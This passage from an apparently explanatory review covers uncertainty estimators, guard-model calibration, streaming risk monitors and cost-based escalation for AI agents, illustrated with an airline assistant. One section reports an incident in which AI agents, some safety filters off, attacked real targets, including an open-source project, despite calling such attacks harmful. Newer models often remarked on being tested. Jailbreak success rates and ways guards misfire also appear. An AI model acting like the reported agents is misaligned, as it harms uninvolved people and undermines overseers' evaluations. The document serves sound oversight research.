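| Uncertain | A customer with two bookings writes "please change my flight" | Somebody wants a refund sent to a new card, and the assistant pays in six samples and refuses in four |

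An uncertainty flag catches the cases in the bottom row, which include the suspicious refund but also the ambiguous booking, where the assistant only needs to ask a clarifying question. If the assistant would confidently carry out 30 of the day's 40 harmful requests, a score that measures only uncertainty ranks those 30 no higher for review than questions about check-in.

Estimators differ in whether they can reach the confident and harmful case:

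| Estimator | Can it flag the three hundred cancellations? |
|---|---|
| Token probability, semantic entropy | Only if the model is torn between complying and refusing |
| Ensemble | Only if some members learned to refuse and others didn't |
| Conformal set | Only if refusal is among the options and gets enough probability to join the set |
| Distance from past requests | Only if the fraud looks unusual, for instance because of the number of bookings |
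| Stated confidence, P(True) | Not reliably if the prompt is about correctness, but possibly if it is about harm |
| Probe or classifier trained on harm | Yes, if its training examples resemble this case |

The methods in the first four rows depend on a side effect, such as hesitation or an odd-looking request. Those in the last row measure harm directly, as the high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues do. P(True) can also fit the last row if the model is asked whether an action would hurt somebody instead of whether an answer is true.

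### Hesitation in models trained to refuse

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, found some of the best early evidence for hesitation. They used Llama 2 models, which are now several generations old, and tried the same four signals on three jobs. Two of the signals were the probability of the whole answer and semantic entropy. The third, predictive entropy, averages the negative log-probability of several sampled answers without grouping them by meaning. The fourth counts hedge words such as "perhaps" in the answer. For models trained on human preferences, the AUROCs were:

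| Signal | Wrong answers (average of five question sets) | Unanswerable questions | Unsafe responses, AttaQ | Unsafe responses, AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Hedge words | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The three signals based on probabilities were about equally good at detecting wrong answers. Withholding the quarter of trivia answers with the highest semantic entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 92.6%. On school mathematics, however, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.43.

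Hedge words were the best signal for unanswerable questions, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred. A threshold on the number of hedge words caught about half of these questions while rejecting 10% of the answerable ones. Hedge words also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones that the model got wrong, scoring 0.72 while the other three signals all scored below 0.5.

The safety tests used AttaQ and AutoDAN, two sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The preference-trained model responded safely to about 92% of the prompts in each. When Tomani and colleagues withheld the 10% of responses with the lowest probability, 95.1% of the remaining responses were safe on AttaQ and 99.4% on AutoDAN. The withheld responses therefore included about 44% of the unsafe responses on AttaQ and 93% on AutoDAN.

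On AttaQ, neither Llama 2 without preference training nor Vicuna, a version trained to follow instructions, showed this pattern. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.57. This fits the idea that hesitation comes from training to refuse. If so, a model may not hesitate over harms its developers never trained it to refuse, and cancelling flights for the wrong person could easily be one of them.

The AUROC of 0.99 may overstate how well the signal detects danger. All the prompts were attacks, so the test compares harmful responses with safe ones, and most of the safe ones were probably refusals. The labelling method looks for stock refusal phrases. Refusals are formulaic, which gives them a high probability, while the probability of any other answer falls as it gets longer. The signal may therefore have distinguished refusals from all other responses. An airline's assistant rarely refuses, and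 the same measure would rate many of its ordinary long answers as uncertain.

The results also depended on the labelling method. Tomani and colleagues replaced the keyword labels for the AttaQ responses with labels from Llama Guard, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.52, while that of hedge words rose from 0.51 to 0.92. An airline that used the keyword labels would conclude that hedge words are useless for safety, but with Llama Guard's labels it might choose them over semantic entropy. Tomani and colleagues preferred the keyword labels because they matched the majority verdicts of three people on AutoDAN, where Llama Guard had labelled every response safe.

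### Classifiers that score danger

Llama Guard is a guard model, a language model that gives each prompt or response a probability of being unsafe. This probability is a danger score, and uncertainty is highest when the probability is near 50%.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as routers that automatically block or pass some cases and defer the rest. Suppose the airline blocks every request that scores above 90%, passes every request below 10%, and has staff review those in between. An overconfident error then lets a harmful request through unreviewed, while correct but underconfident verdicts fill the review queue. Calibration matters more here than with a fixed review rate, because the size of each score now decides whether a person reviews the request.

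Guard models that rank texts well can still have poor confidence estimates. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 guard models on safe and unsafe texts held out of their own model's training. Their results include the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. They also include F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe texts that get flagged, at a threshold of 50%.

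| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.828 | 0.138 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.848 | 0.109 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.849 | 0.088 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.095 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.758 | 0.127 |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best of all 13 models, but it was worse calibrated than Llama Guard 3, which ranked them clearly less well. Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all examples that each guard got wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these errors than their own model, LLaDA-Guard, and staff would see none of them under the airline's routing rule.

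Another measure, the negative log-likelihood, can rise sharply because of a few extreme errors. It gives a guard a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the guard gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.92 if the guard gave the correct label 40%, and 6.9 if it gave it 0.1%. Llama Guard 4 averaged 1.69 and LLaDA-Guard 0.33, a far larger gap than the one between their calibration errors.

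Lek and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to training most guards to predict a single word, the verdict, which means they can rely on suggestive phrases. When the researchers revealed prompts piece by piece, several guards jumped from low scores to near-certainty as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. WildGuard misclassified 23% of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as questions about killing a mosquito. In another test, the researchers paired the same safe response with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one, and had each guard judge only the response. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 6 for LLaDA-Guard.

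LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how well each label explains the whole text:

s = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If the text is three times as probable under the "unsafe" label, the guard gives it a 75% chance of being unsafe. This assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 40 of the airline's 1,000 requests are harmful, the odds that a request is harmful are 1 to 24 before the guard reads it. The same threefold ratio raises them to 3 to 24, a probability of 11%. A threshold of 50% chosen on a balanced test set would therefore flag many harmless requests.

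Changing the format of the input can worsen calibration much more. Pham and colleagues tested guards on transcripts of agents at work and on cases where the input included the rules to enforce. Every public guard they tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points in at least one of these settings. A guard trained on chat messages could therefore be confidently wrong about a log of the assistant's commands, even if it recognises the same intention in a customer's message.

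Training a guard on several formats helps it handle unfamiliar ones. Pham and colleagues rewrote 1,000 safety cases as prompts, responses, conversations and records of one or more agents, then trained a guard with 0.6 billion parameters on them, penalising overconfidence more than underconfidence. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats, its F1 rose by 45 points on average and its calibration error fell by 35. Its performance on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed.

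### The risk of an unfinished answer

A guard that judges finished responses can block an unsafe one only after the model has written it. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate the risk after the first few tokens. They define risk as the probability that the full response will be unsafe, given the prompt and the text generated so far. To measure it, they sample 16 continuations from the same point and have a classifier judge each one. If four are judged unsafe, the estimated risk is 0.25.

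Sampling 16 continuations for every answer would be slow, so Huang and colleagues trained another model, ProbGuard, to predict the share directly. Its input includes the 50 most probable tokens at each step so far, with their probabilities. It doesn't need the activations of the model it monitors, so it can work with models from different families.

This definition makes the difference between risk and uncertainty easy to calculate. The uncertainty here is the entropy of the outcome, safe or unsafe:

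| Unsafe continuations out of 16 | Risk | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 16 | 1 | 0 bits |

Entropy is highest in the middle row, and it is the same for a response that will certainly be safe as for one that will certainly be dangerous. An airline that ranked cases by entropy would review the middle row first and have no reason to review the last row before the first.

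Huang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with 13 other methods, including stated confidence and P(True), on three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. For Qwen3-8B on one set of prompts, the Brier scores after ten tokens were:

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| ProbGuard | 0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard-stream, a guard for unfinished text | 0.115 |
| Stated confidence | 0.152 |
| P(True) | 0.256 |
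| Llama Guard 3 | 0.401 |

The comparison favours ProbGuard because it was trained to predict the quantity being scored, while ordinary guards were trained to classify text as it stands. Huang and colleagues attribute its success to the token probabilities. But for Qwen3-8B, a version that was given only the tokens the model chose had a Brier score of 0.016, so most of the improvement must have come from elsewhere, probably from training on measured risks. The probabilities helped more with Llama 3, cutting the Brier score from 0.029 to 0.023.

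ProbGuard can also use its estimates to stop an answer. Huang and colleagues used six kinds of jailbreak on Qwen3-8B with 100 harmful requests, and on average 54% of the attempts succeeded. When ProbGuard could stop an answer after ten tokens, 0.8% succeeded, compared with 3.7% for Llama Guard 3. The requests were all harmful, so the test doesn't show how many harmless answers ProbGuard would interrupt. ProbGuard also learned from rough risk estimates, each based on 16 continuations. With 128 continuations, 3.6% of cases would have moved to the other side of the safety threshold.

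### An attack that the model called harmful

A model can also recognise harm without acting on that knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, encountered this in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of their hacking abilities. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and flagged 19. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real open-source software project. AISI says no harm resulted.

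AISI replayed the scenario for a follow-up published in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. But when AISI asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

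The separate question therefore revealed information that the model's choice of action did not reflect. This supports checking for harm in a separate step that can block the action, as Claude Code's classifier does. The check would still miss some cases, since the model called the attack harmful "often" but not always.

We can learn less about uncertainty from the incident. Neither a model's answer about whether an attack is harmful nor the frequency of its attacks is an uncertainty score. The model's token probabilities may or may not have shown hesitation before it attacked. But an estimator that measured only uncertainty about whether the attack would succeed could have correctly given it a low score, because the model knew how to carry it out.

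### Why calibrated steps don't make a calibrated task

An agent may take dozens of steps before anybody sees the result, so its operators need to know how likely the whole task is to go wrong. The obvious method is to multiply the agent's confidence in each step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives a small counterexample to this method, which works as follows for the airline. The assistant has to find a booking and then move it to another flight. It gets each step right in half of all tasks and states 50% confidence each time, so both steps are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of success, but the true figure depends on how the steps are related:

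| Relation between the steps | Successful tasks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Success at one step has no bearing on the other | 25 |
| The same bookings cause trouble at both steps | 50 |
| Bookings that are easy to find are impossible to move, and the reverse | 0 |

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

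With both rates at 0.5, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives the three results in the table for correlations of 0, 1 and −1. The range of possible results can grow with the number of steps. If ten steps each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying their rates gives a task success rate of 35%. The actual rate is 90% if the steps always fail together, and zero if exactly one step fails in every task, with each step failing equally often.

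The calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, which isn't true of an agent that notices a mistake and tries again. The survey also measured the correlation between step outcomes in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores. It was positive in both models tested, and after the first few steps, multiplying underestimated how often the agents had made no mistakes so far.

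Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Cancelling one booking is routine for the airline's assistant, so a detector that checks each command separately could fail to flag any of the three hundred cancellations.

### Stated confidence against the step number

Instead of multiplying, the agent can estimate at every step the chance that the whole task will succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* tested this on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one encyclopedia article. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B could take up to six steps to search and answer, and it succeeded 65.7% of the time.

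The study compared the agent's estimates with a deliberately crude baseline that used only the current step number. The baseline learned from other runs how often tasks succeed once an agent reaches that step.

| Score | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance that the task will succeed | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| Product of the stated confidences in each step so far | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
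| Step number alone | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

The stated chance had a slightly higher AUROC than the step number but worse calibration, and neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Stating 50% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than this agent's. The product of step confidences ranked the runs significantly better than the step number did, though multiplying them has no general justification.

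The agent went from underconfident to overconfident over the course of a run, which the average calibration error does not show. At the first step, its stated chance of success was 17 percentage points too low, and at the sixth it was 32 points too high. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, and 13% of them succeeded. The agent was therefore most overconfident in long runs, most of which were about to fail, where a warning would have been most useful. Recalibrating all steps together cut the overall calibration error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

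A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 71.7% of the time on the same questions, but its calibration error was twice as large (0.248) and it was overconfident at every step. Its stated chance of success ranked the runs significantly better than the step number did, though the step number was of little use here because the runs averaged only 2.7 steps. In ALFWorld, where agents had up to 50 steps, the step number helped to predict success and the stated chance did not. So stated confidence was sometimes useful, but it wasn't consistently better than counting steps.

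Studies of agents can easily make a score look better than it is. Of the HotpotQA runs that finished in exactly three steps, 77% succeeded. A baseline that also used each run's final length had an AUROC of 0.645, the highest in the comparison, but nobody monitoring a run can know its final length in advance.

### Scores that run backwards

Other scores can become misleading when the task or model changes. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o-mini, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.5-9B, as agents that talk to customers and use tools. One benchmark, BFCL-v4, has 200 general tool-use tasks. The others simulate customer service for a shop, a telecoms company and an airline. The AUROCs below measure how well a confidence score predicts success, so a value under 0.5 means the agent tended to get higher confidence scores when it failed.

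| Score | Agent | Best result shown | Worst result shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability in the least confident turn | GPT-4o-mini | 0.72 (shop) | 0.24 (telecoms) |
| Probability of the whole action | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.73 (telecoms, average of all turns) | 0.23 (telecoms, first turn only) |
| P(True) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.82 (BFCL-v4) | 0.23 (airline) |

In the second row, only the method of combining the turns changes, while the agent, tasks and token probabilities stay the same. That change is enough to turn a useful score into a misleading one. With GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks, withholding the runs that the first score marked as least confident would have left a lower success rate among the rest than withholding runs at random.

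Such reversals were common among scores based on token probabilities. Of 240 combinations of score, model and benchmark, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5. Many of these could be due to chance, since the airline benchmark has only 50 tasks and some agents failed or succeeded on very few of them. But in 21 cases the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, and chance alone would produce about six such cases if none of the scores contained any information.

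Agreement between repeated runs was often a better signal. Bouchard and Chauhan ran each agent three more times on the same task and had another language model judge whether the outcomes matched the original. The AUROC was 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks but only 0.34 for GPT-4o-mini on the telecoms tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded just 11% of the time there, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, which can also have matching outcomes. Like semantic entropy, agreement between runs misses mistakes that an agent makes consistently.

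### Scoring a run before it ends

All of Bouchard and Chauhan's main scores could be calculated only after a run had finished. Repeated runs are a particular problem for a working airline, because three more attempts at a rebooking could change three more real tickets unless the assistant works on a copy of the system. In a test closer to live monitoring, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action. This predicted failure on the airline tasks with an AUROC of at most 0.588.

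The scores were also tested on whether the agent completed its task, not whether it caused harm. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving up, or succeed at a harmful task. Bouchard and Chauhan warn that using such a score as a safety gate without testing it on the actual model and task could create false assurance. ProbGuard shows that a score can be used to stop harmful text early, but its tests involved written answers rather than actions in a live system.

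*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* argues that the useful quantity for deciding whether to interrupt an agent is the intervention advantage, the expected gain from stepping in now instead of letting the agent continue. Suppose two refund tasks each have a 70% chance of going wrong. In one, the agent is about to send money to the wrong account, and a person can still stop it. In the other, the money has already gone. An estimator that scores only the chance of failure, however accurate, gives both tasks the same score, even though stepping in can stop the payment only in the first.

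## What to do when estimators disagree

If one estimator flags a €100 refund and another lets it through, the airline has to decide whether to pay for a review. That decision depends on how likely a mistake is, how much it would cost, and how much the review costs.

### The cost rule

A review is worth paying for when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent:

escalate if P(error) × cost of an error > cost of a review

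If a review costs €5 and a wrong refund costs €100, the airline should escalate refunds with an error probability above 5%. For a booking change that costs €20 to put right, the threshold is 25%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold minimises the expected cost when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and that a constant bias in either direction raises it. If an estimator understates every risk by three percentage points, a refund with a 7% chance of being wrong scores 4%, so the assistant issues it without review. The expected loss is €7, which is €2 more than the review would have cost.

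The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for a reviewer error rate r:

escalate if (P(error) − r) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If reviewers get 2% of these refunds wrong, the cut-off rises from 5% to 7%.

Language models don't reliably apply the rule on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models make predictions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating the case for review. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical predictor was on similar cases. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, and GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. If an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate when accuracy is below 75% and act when it is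 above. When the prompt stated this cost ratio and GPT-5-mini was allowed more reasoning, it chose the option with the lower expected cost in 87.1% of cases, up from 64.7%.

A deployed assistant rarely gets such an accuracy figure. Without one, GPT-5-mini escalated as if its average accuracy were 80%, close to the true 78%. But the implied accuracy ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some online comments. The airline would do better to apply the cost rule outside the model, using a score it has calibrated on its own cases.

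### When a good order is enough

With a fixed review rate, only the order of the scores matters, so the airline doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It may not need them to set a threshold either, if it can test several thresholds on labelled cases. *UCCI* (2026), which studies when to pass a question from a cheap model to an expensive one, proves that under certain assumptions the cheapest policy is a threshold on the calibrated error probability. Its calibration step preserves the order of the raw scores, so a threshold on the raw score can give the same policy.

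When some errors cost more than others, an estimator needs to give accurate probabilities as well as rank actions correctly. A €2,000 refund with a 3% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of €60, while a €40 seat change with a 30% chance has an expected loss of €12. If staff can review only one, they should review the refund, although the seat change is more likely to be wrong. An estimator that scores the two at 0.5% and 30% still ranks them correctly, but the refund's expected loss then appears to be €10, so staff review the seat change instead.

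### Policies for a thousand requests

In the example of 1,000 requests, estimators A and B each flag 100 and catch 30 of the 40 harmful ones, but they share only 50 flags. If a review costs 1 and reviewers make no mistakes, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Reviews | Harmful requests missed | Total cost if a miss costs 5 | Total cost if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one estimator | 100 | 10 | 150 | 300 |
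| Escalate if either flags | 150 | 4 | 170 | 230 |
| Escalate only if both flag | 50 | 16 | 130 | 370 |
| Escalate only if they disagree | 100 | 28 | 240 | 660 |

Compared with using one estimator, the either-flags policy adds 50 reviews and catches six more harmful requests, while the both-flag policy saves 50 reviews and misses six more. The either-flags policy is therefore better if missing a harmful request is worse than doing 50/6 ≈ 8.3 extra reviews, and the both-flag policy is better if it is less bad than that. Using one estimator is never the best choice here, except at exactly 50/6, where all three policies tie.

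Of the requests that both estimators flag, 48% are harmful, compared with 12% of those that only one flags and about 0.5% of those that neither flags. The number of flags is therefore a crude risk score with three levels. Under the cost rule, the airline should review every level at which the risk times the cost of a miss exceeds 1. Keeping only A breaks this rule, because the airline would review the 50 requests that only A flags and ignore the 50 that only B flags, even though both groups are equally risky.

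Validating the estimators and keeping the better one makes more sense when their separate flags differ in quality. If A's 50 separate flags contained nine harmful requests and B's 50 contained three, using A alone would be the best policy whenever missing a harmful request was between about 5.6 and 16.7 times as bad as having to review one flag. One estimator is also easier to monitor than two, and a second that closely correlates with the first adds little.

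The table doesn't show that combining estimators improves detection, because the policies use different numbers of reviews. A alone might do as well if it could also flag 150 requests. If the next 50 it flagged included seven harmful ones, it would miss three, one fewer than the either-flags policy. A fair test gives every policy the same review rate, for example by raising both thresholds until A and B together flag only 100 requests. Agnimo and colleagues compare estimators this way, measuring the quality of the remaining answers at each rejection rate.

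### Combining scores instead of flags

Flags discard most of the information in the scores, so an alternative is to train a small model that combines the scores into one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) used logistic regression to combine an entropy score with a probe trained on right and wrong answers. The paper tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of general and medical questions. On trivia, semantic entropy detected errors better than the probe for Llama 3.2 3B (AUROC 0.884 against 0.813), but the probe did better for Qwen3 4B (0.888 against 0.844). The rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.34–0.54.

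Averaged over the four models, a score combining entropy with the probe detected errors better than entropy alone on all three question sets. Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, and the probe could tell some of the right ones from the wrong ones. With Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, no entropy threshold could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the model left nearly every question unanswered. Adding the probe reduced the lowest error rate the system could reach. The main exception was on the hardest medical questions, where combining the probe with semantic entropy did not reliably help the system meet its target error rate.

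Combining scores doesn't always help. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a trained combination of several scores on science questions with Qwen3-4B. At the same risk limit, the system answered 77.2% of questions with the combination and 84.9% with a simple token-probability score, and the combination did not make the system exceed the limit less often. The multiple-choice format made three of the token-probability scores identical, so the combination may have had little new information to use.

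Running the more compute-intensive estimator only on doubtful cases saves compute. Google did this in its tests with probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash. If semantic entropy needs ten extra answers per request, scoring all 1,000 requests takes 10,000 answers, while scoring only the 200 with middling token probabilities takes 2,000. But if A is the estimator that runs on every request, B can recover the six harmful requests that A missed only if A gave them middling scores.

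### Disagreement as a reason to review

Reviewing only the disagreements does badly in the table because it skips the requests that both estimators flag, which are the riskiest. Disagreement can also be a poor score by itself. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) compared the outputs of copies of one model stored at different numerical precisions. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, answering only the 80% of questions on which the copies agreed most raised accuracy from 49.6% to 53.8%, but using ordinary entropy to choose the questions raised it to 53.7%. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, disagreement was worse than entropy. Copies of the same model share most of their mistakes, so this result is weak evidence about other kinds of disagreement, such as between a probe and an ensemble.

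Disagreements are more useful than agreements for deciding which estimator to keep, because the outcome of a request can't favour either A or B if both made the same decision. If only A flags a request, a review shows which of them was right. The airline also needs to review some requests that neither flags, though this is slow because a random sample of 50 from the 850 unflagged requests would contain a harmful one less than a quarter of the time.

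### Conformal guarantees after combining

Combining conformal sets can weaken their guarantee. Suppose two estimators each produce sets that contain the right action for 90% of requests. The airline might keep only the actions that appear in both sets, since smaller sets mean fewer escalations. But if the two sets miss the right action on different requests, their intersection misses it 20% of the time. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) gives a general guarantee of 1 − Kα for the intersection of K sets, each with error rate α.

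The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that a majority vote, which keeps each action that appears in more than half of the sets, guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α however many sets there are. For 90% sets, that is at least 80%. Keeping every action that appears in any set preserves the 90% guarantee but leads to more escalations. It is simpler to combine the scores first and then calibrate the combined score once, on cases that weren't used to build it.

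Choosing among scores can also break the guarantee. Suppose the airline calibrates ten scores on the same 99 cases and keeps the one with the smallest sets. They may be small because the score is good, or because the 99 cases happened to suit it and made the threshold too strict. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) explains that the choice treats the calibration cases differently from the new request, so they are no longer exchangeable. Wang and Wang (2026) say in *Localized conformal model selection* that this often causes systematic undercoverage. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) offers a correction, but an airline with enough labelled cases can instead choose the score on one batch and calibrate it on another.

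### Correcting the score with past reviews

Reviews also produce labels that can improve the estimator. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, built a system called CARE around this idea, for decisions with two possible answers. It has four parts:

1. A correction model learns from past reviews where the AI and the reviewers differ. It is a Gaussian process, which applies what it learned from one case to similar cases.
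2. A conformal method calibrates the corrected confidence. It reuses the same reviews and allows for the fact that they are not a random sample.
3. The system accepts the corrected decision if its confidence exceeds a threshold for that input, and otherwise escalates.
4. A separate rule can escalate further cases because their labels would teach the correction model most.

The standard method in their comparison sets a conformal threshold on the AI's original confidence and learns nothing from later reviews. With a target of at most 5% wrong final decisions, the shares of cases sent to review were:

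| Dataset | Decision | Standard method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Will this driving scenario come close to a collision? | 50.3% | 26.6% |
| HateBench, with the Perspective detector | Is this text hateful? | 54.0% | 21.5% |
| iSafetyBench, with stated confidence | Does this workplace video show a hazard? | 57.1% | 21.7% |
| ASIMOV, with inferred confidence | Should the robot carry out this instruction now? | 90.5% | 50.8% |

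Much of the reduction in reviews comes from learning over time. On iSafetyBench, CARE's review rate fell from about 25% in an early stretch of videos to 6.9% in the last 100.

The iSafetyBench experiment also isolates the choice of estimator, because it compares two confidence measures on the same videos and the same initial answers from Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads video frames. Inferred confidence is the distance of the model's hazard probability from 50%. Stated confidence is the probability of "yes" in its reply to a follow-up question. Inferred confidence separated right from wrong answers much better (AUROC 0.803 against 0.642). At a stricter target of 2.5% wrong decisions, replacing inferred with stated confidence raised the standard method's review rate by 28 percentage points but lowered CARE's by 0.7 points.

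CARE depends little on the original confidence because that number is only one input to its estimate of how uncertain the correction is, and the reviews help determine the input's weight. The correction model also uses features of the video, so it can learn which kinds of scene the AI misjudges. A version of CARE with a simple linear correction needed 14.4 points more review when the confidence changed. With a standard conformal threshold on top of a Gaussian process, the amount of review changed by only 1.2 points, so most of the robustness comes from the Gaussian process. In effect, CARE replaces the choice between two ready-made estimators with a third one trained on labels.

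The experiments assume that reviewers are always right and replace them with benchmark labels (or, for nuPlan, a more detailed simulation). They also approximate some of the calculations behind the guarantee. On HateBench, one of the eight detectors tested had an average error of 5.31%, slightly over the target.

### The same accuracy with more review

The choice of score also affects the workload when the AI systems are equally accurate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had 16 agent systems audit 750 clinical cases, for example to determine whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and a threshold on this number decided which audits went to a clinician. Overall reliability is

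R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of audits accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those audits and h is the accuracy of the reviewed ones. No clinicians actually took part, so the researchers assumed that h was 90%.

Without review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting a reliability target of 76% required reviewing 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its correct audits from its errors, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.601 for GPT-5.4. The audits accepted without review were about 84% accurate for Sonnet 5 and 78% for GPT-5.4.

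A better ranking can still require more review, because many systems gave only a few different confidence levels, leaving few thresholds to choose from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five, and the only threshold that met the requirements sent every audit to review. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the highest AUROC of the 16 systems (0.711) but needed review of 61.9% of audits, while MiniMax M3 needed 33.9% with an AUROC of 0.676. Qwen's nearest usable threshold exceeded the reliability target by 11 points, so it sent more audits to review than the target required.

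The researchers chose each threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. Across a range of targets, only 46% of the policies that just met the target on the first half also met it on the second. When the researchers required a margin of five points on the first half, 95% did. An airline that tunes a threshold on last month's requests should therefore expect somewhat worse results next month, even if nothing changes.

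### What the reviewer sees

A single score doesn't show why the system flagged a case. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how information is lost when one part of an agent passes its decision to the next. Suppose an agent chooses among three search queries, with probabilities of either 95%, 3% and 2% or 36%, 34% and 30%. It sends the same query in both cases, so the next component has no information about whether the choice was firm or a near-tie. Passing on a confidence score helps, but the score doesn't distinguish between an ambiguous request, weak evidence and conflicting sources. Those problems need different responses, such as asking the customer, searching again or checking the sources.

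Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal activations, which human reviewers can't read. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, activations were better than a single score or a written description of the uncertainty at predicting whether the model's sampled answers would vary. However, the researchers defined "uncertain" by a threshold on semantic entropy, so the semantic entropy score itself would have predicted it perfectly. The test doesn't show that all single scores lose too much information, or that activations lead to better final decisions.

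The reason for a flag can also change which cases are worth escalating. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) simulated an AI judge that improves when experts label cases. When cases differed only in how many labels they already had, choosing which to label by total uncertainty missed a third of the possible error reduction, while choosing by epistemic uncertainty, the part that more labels can reduce, missed essentially none.

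Lonkar recommends showing human reviewers the evidence along with the score. For a figure from a scanned invoice, this includes the original image, the exact text, any conversion the system applied and the results of consistency checks. An airline could show the customer's message, the proposed action, the competing answers and which estimator raised the flag.

People may catch few errors without such help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces that the participants couldn't see. With only the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong placements and couldn't distinguish them from the right ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt about the wrong placements, people accepted only 36% of the wrong ones and still accepted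 74% of the right ones. But the researchers had added the doubt themselves, knowing which placements were wrong. When they instead used the model's own uncertainty score to decide where to add doubt, it could do more harm than good, because the score detected errors only slightly better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55).

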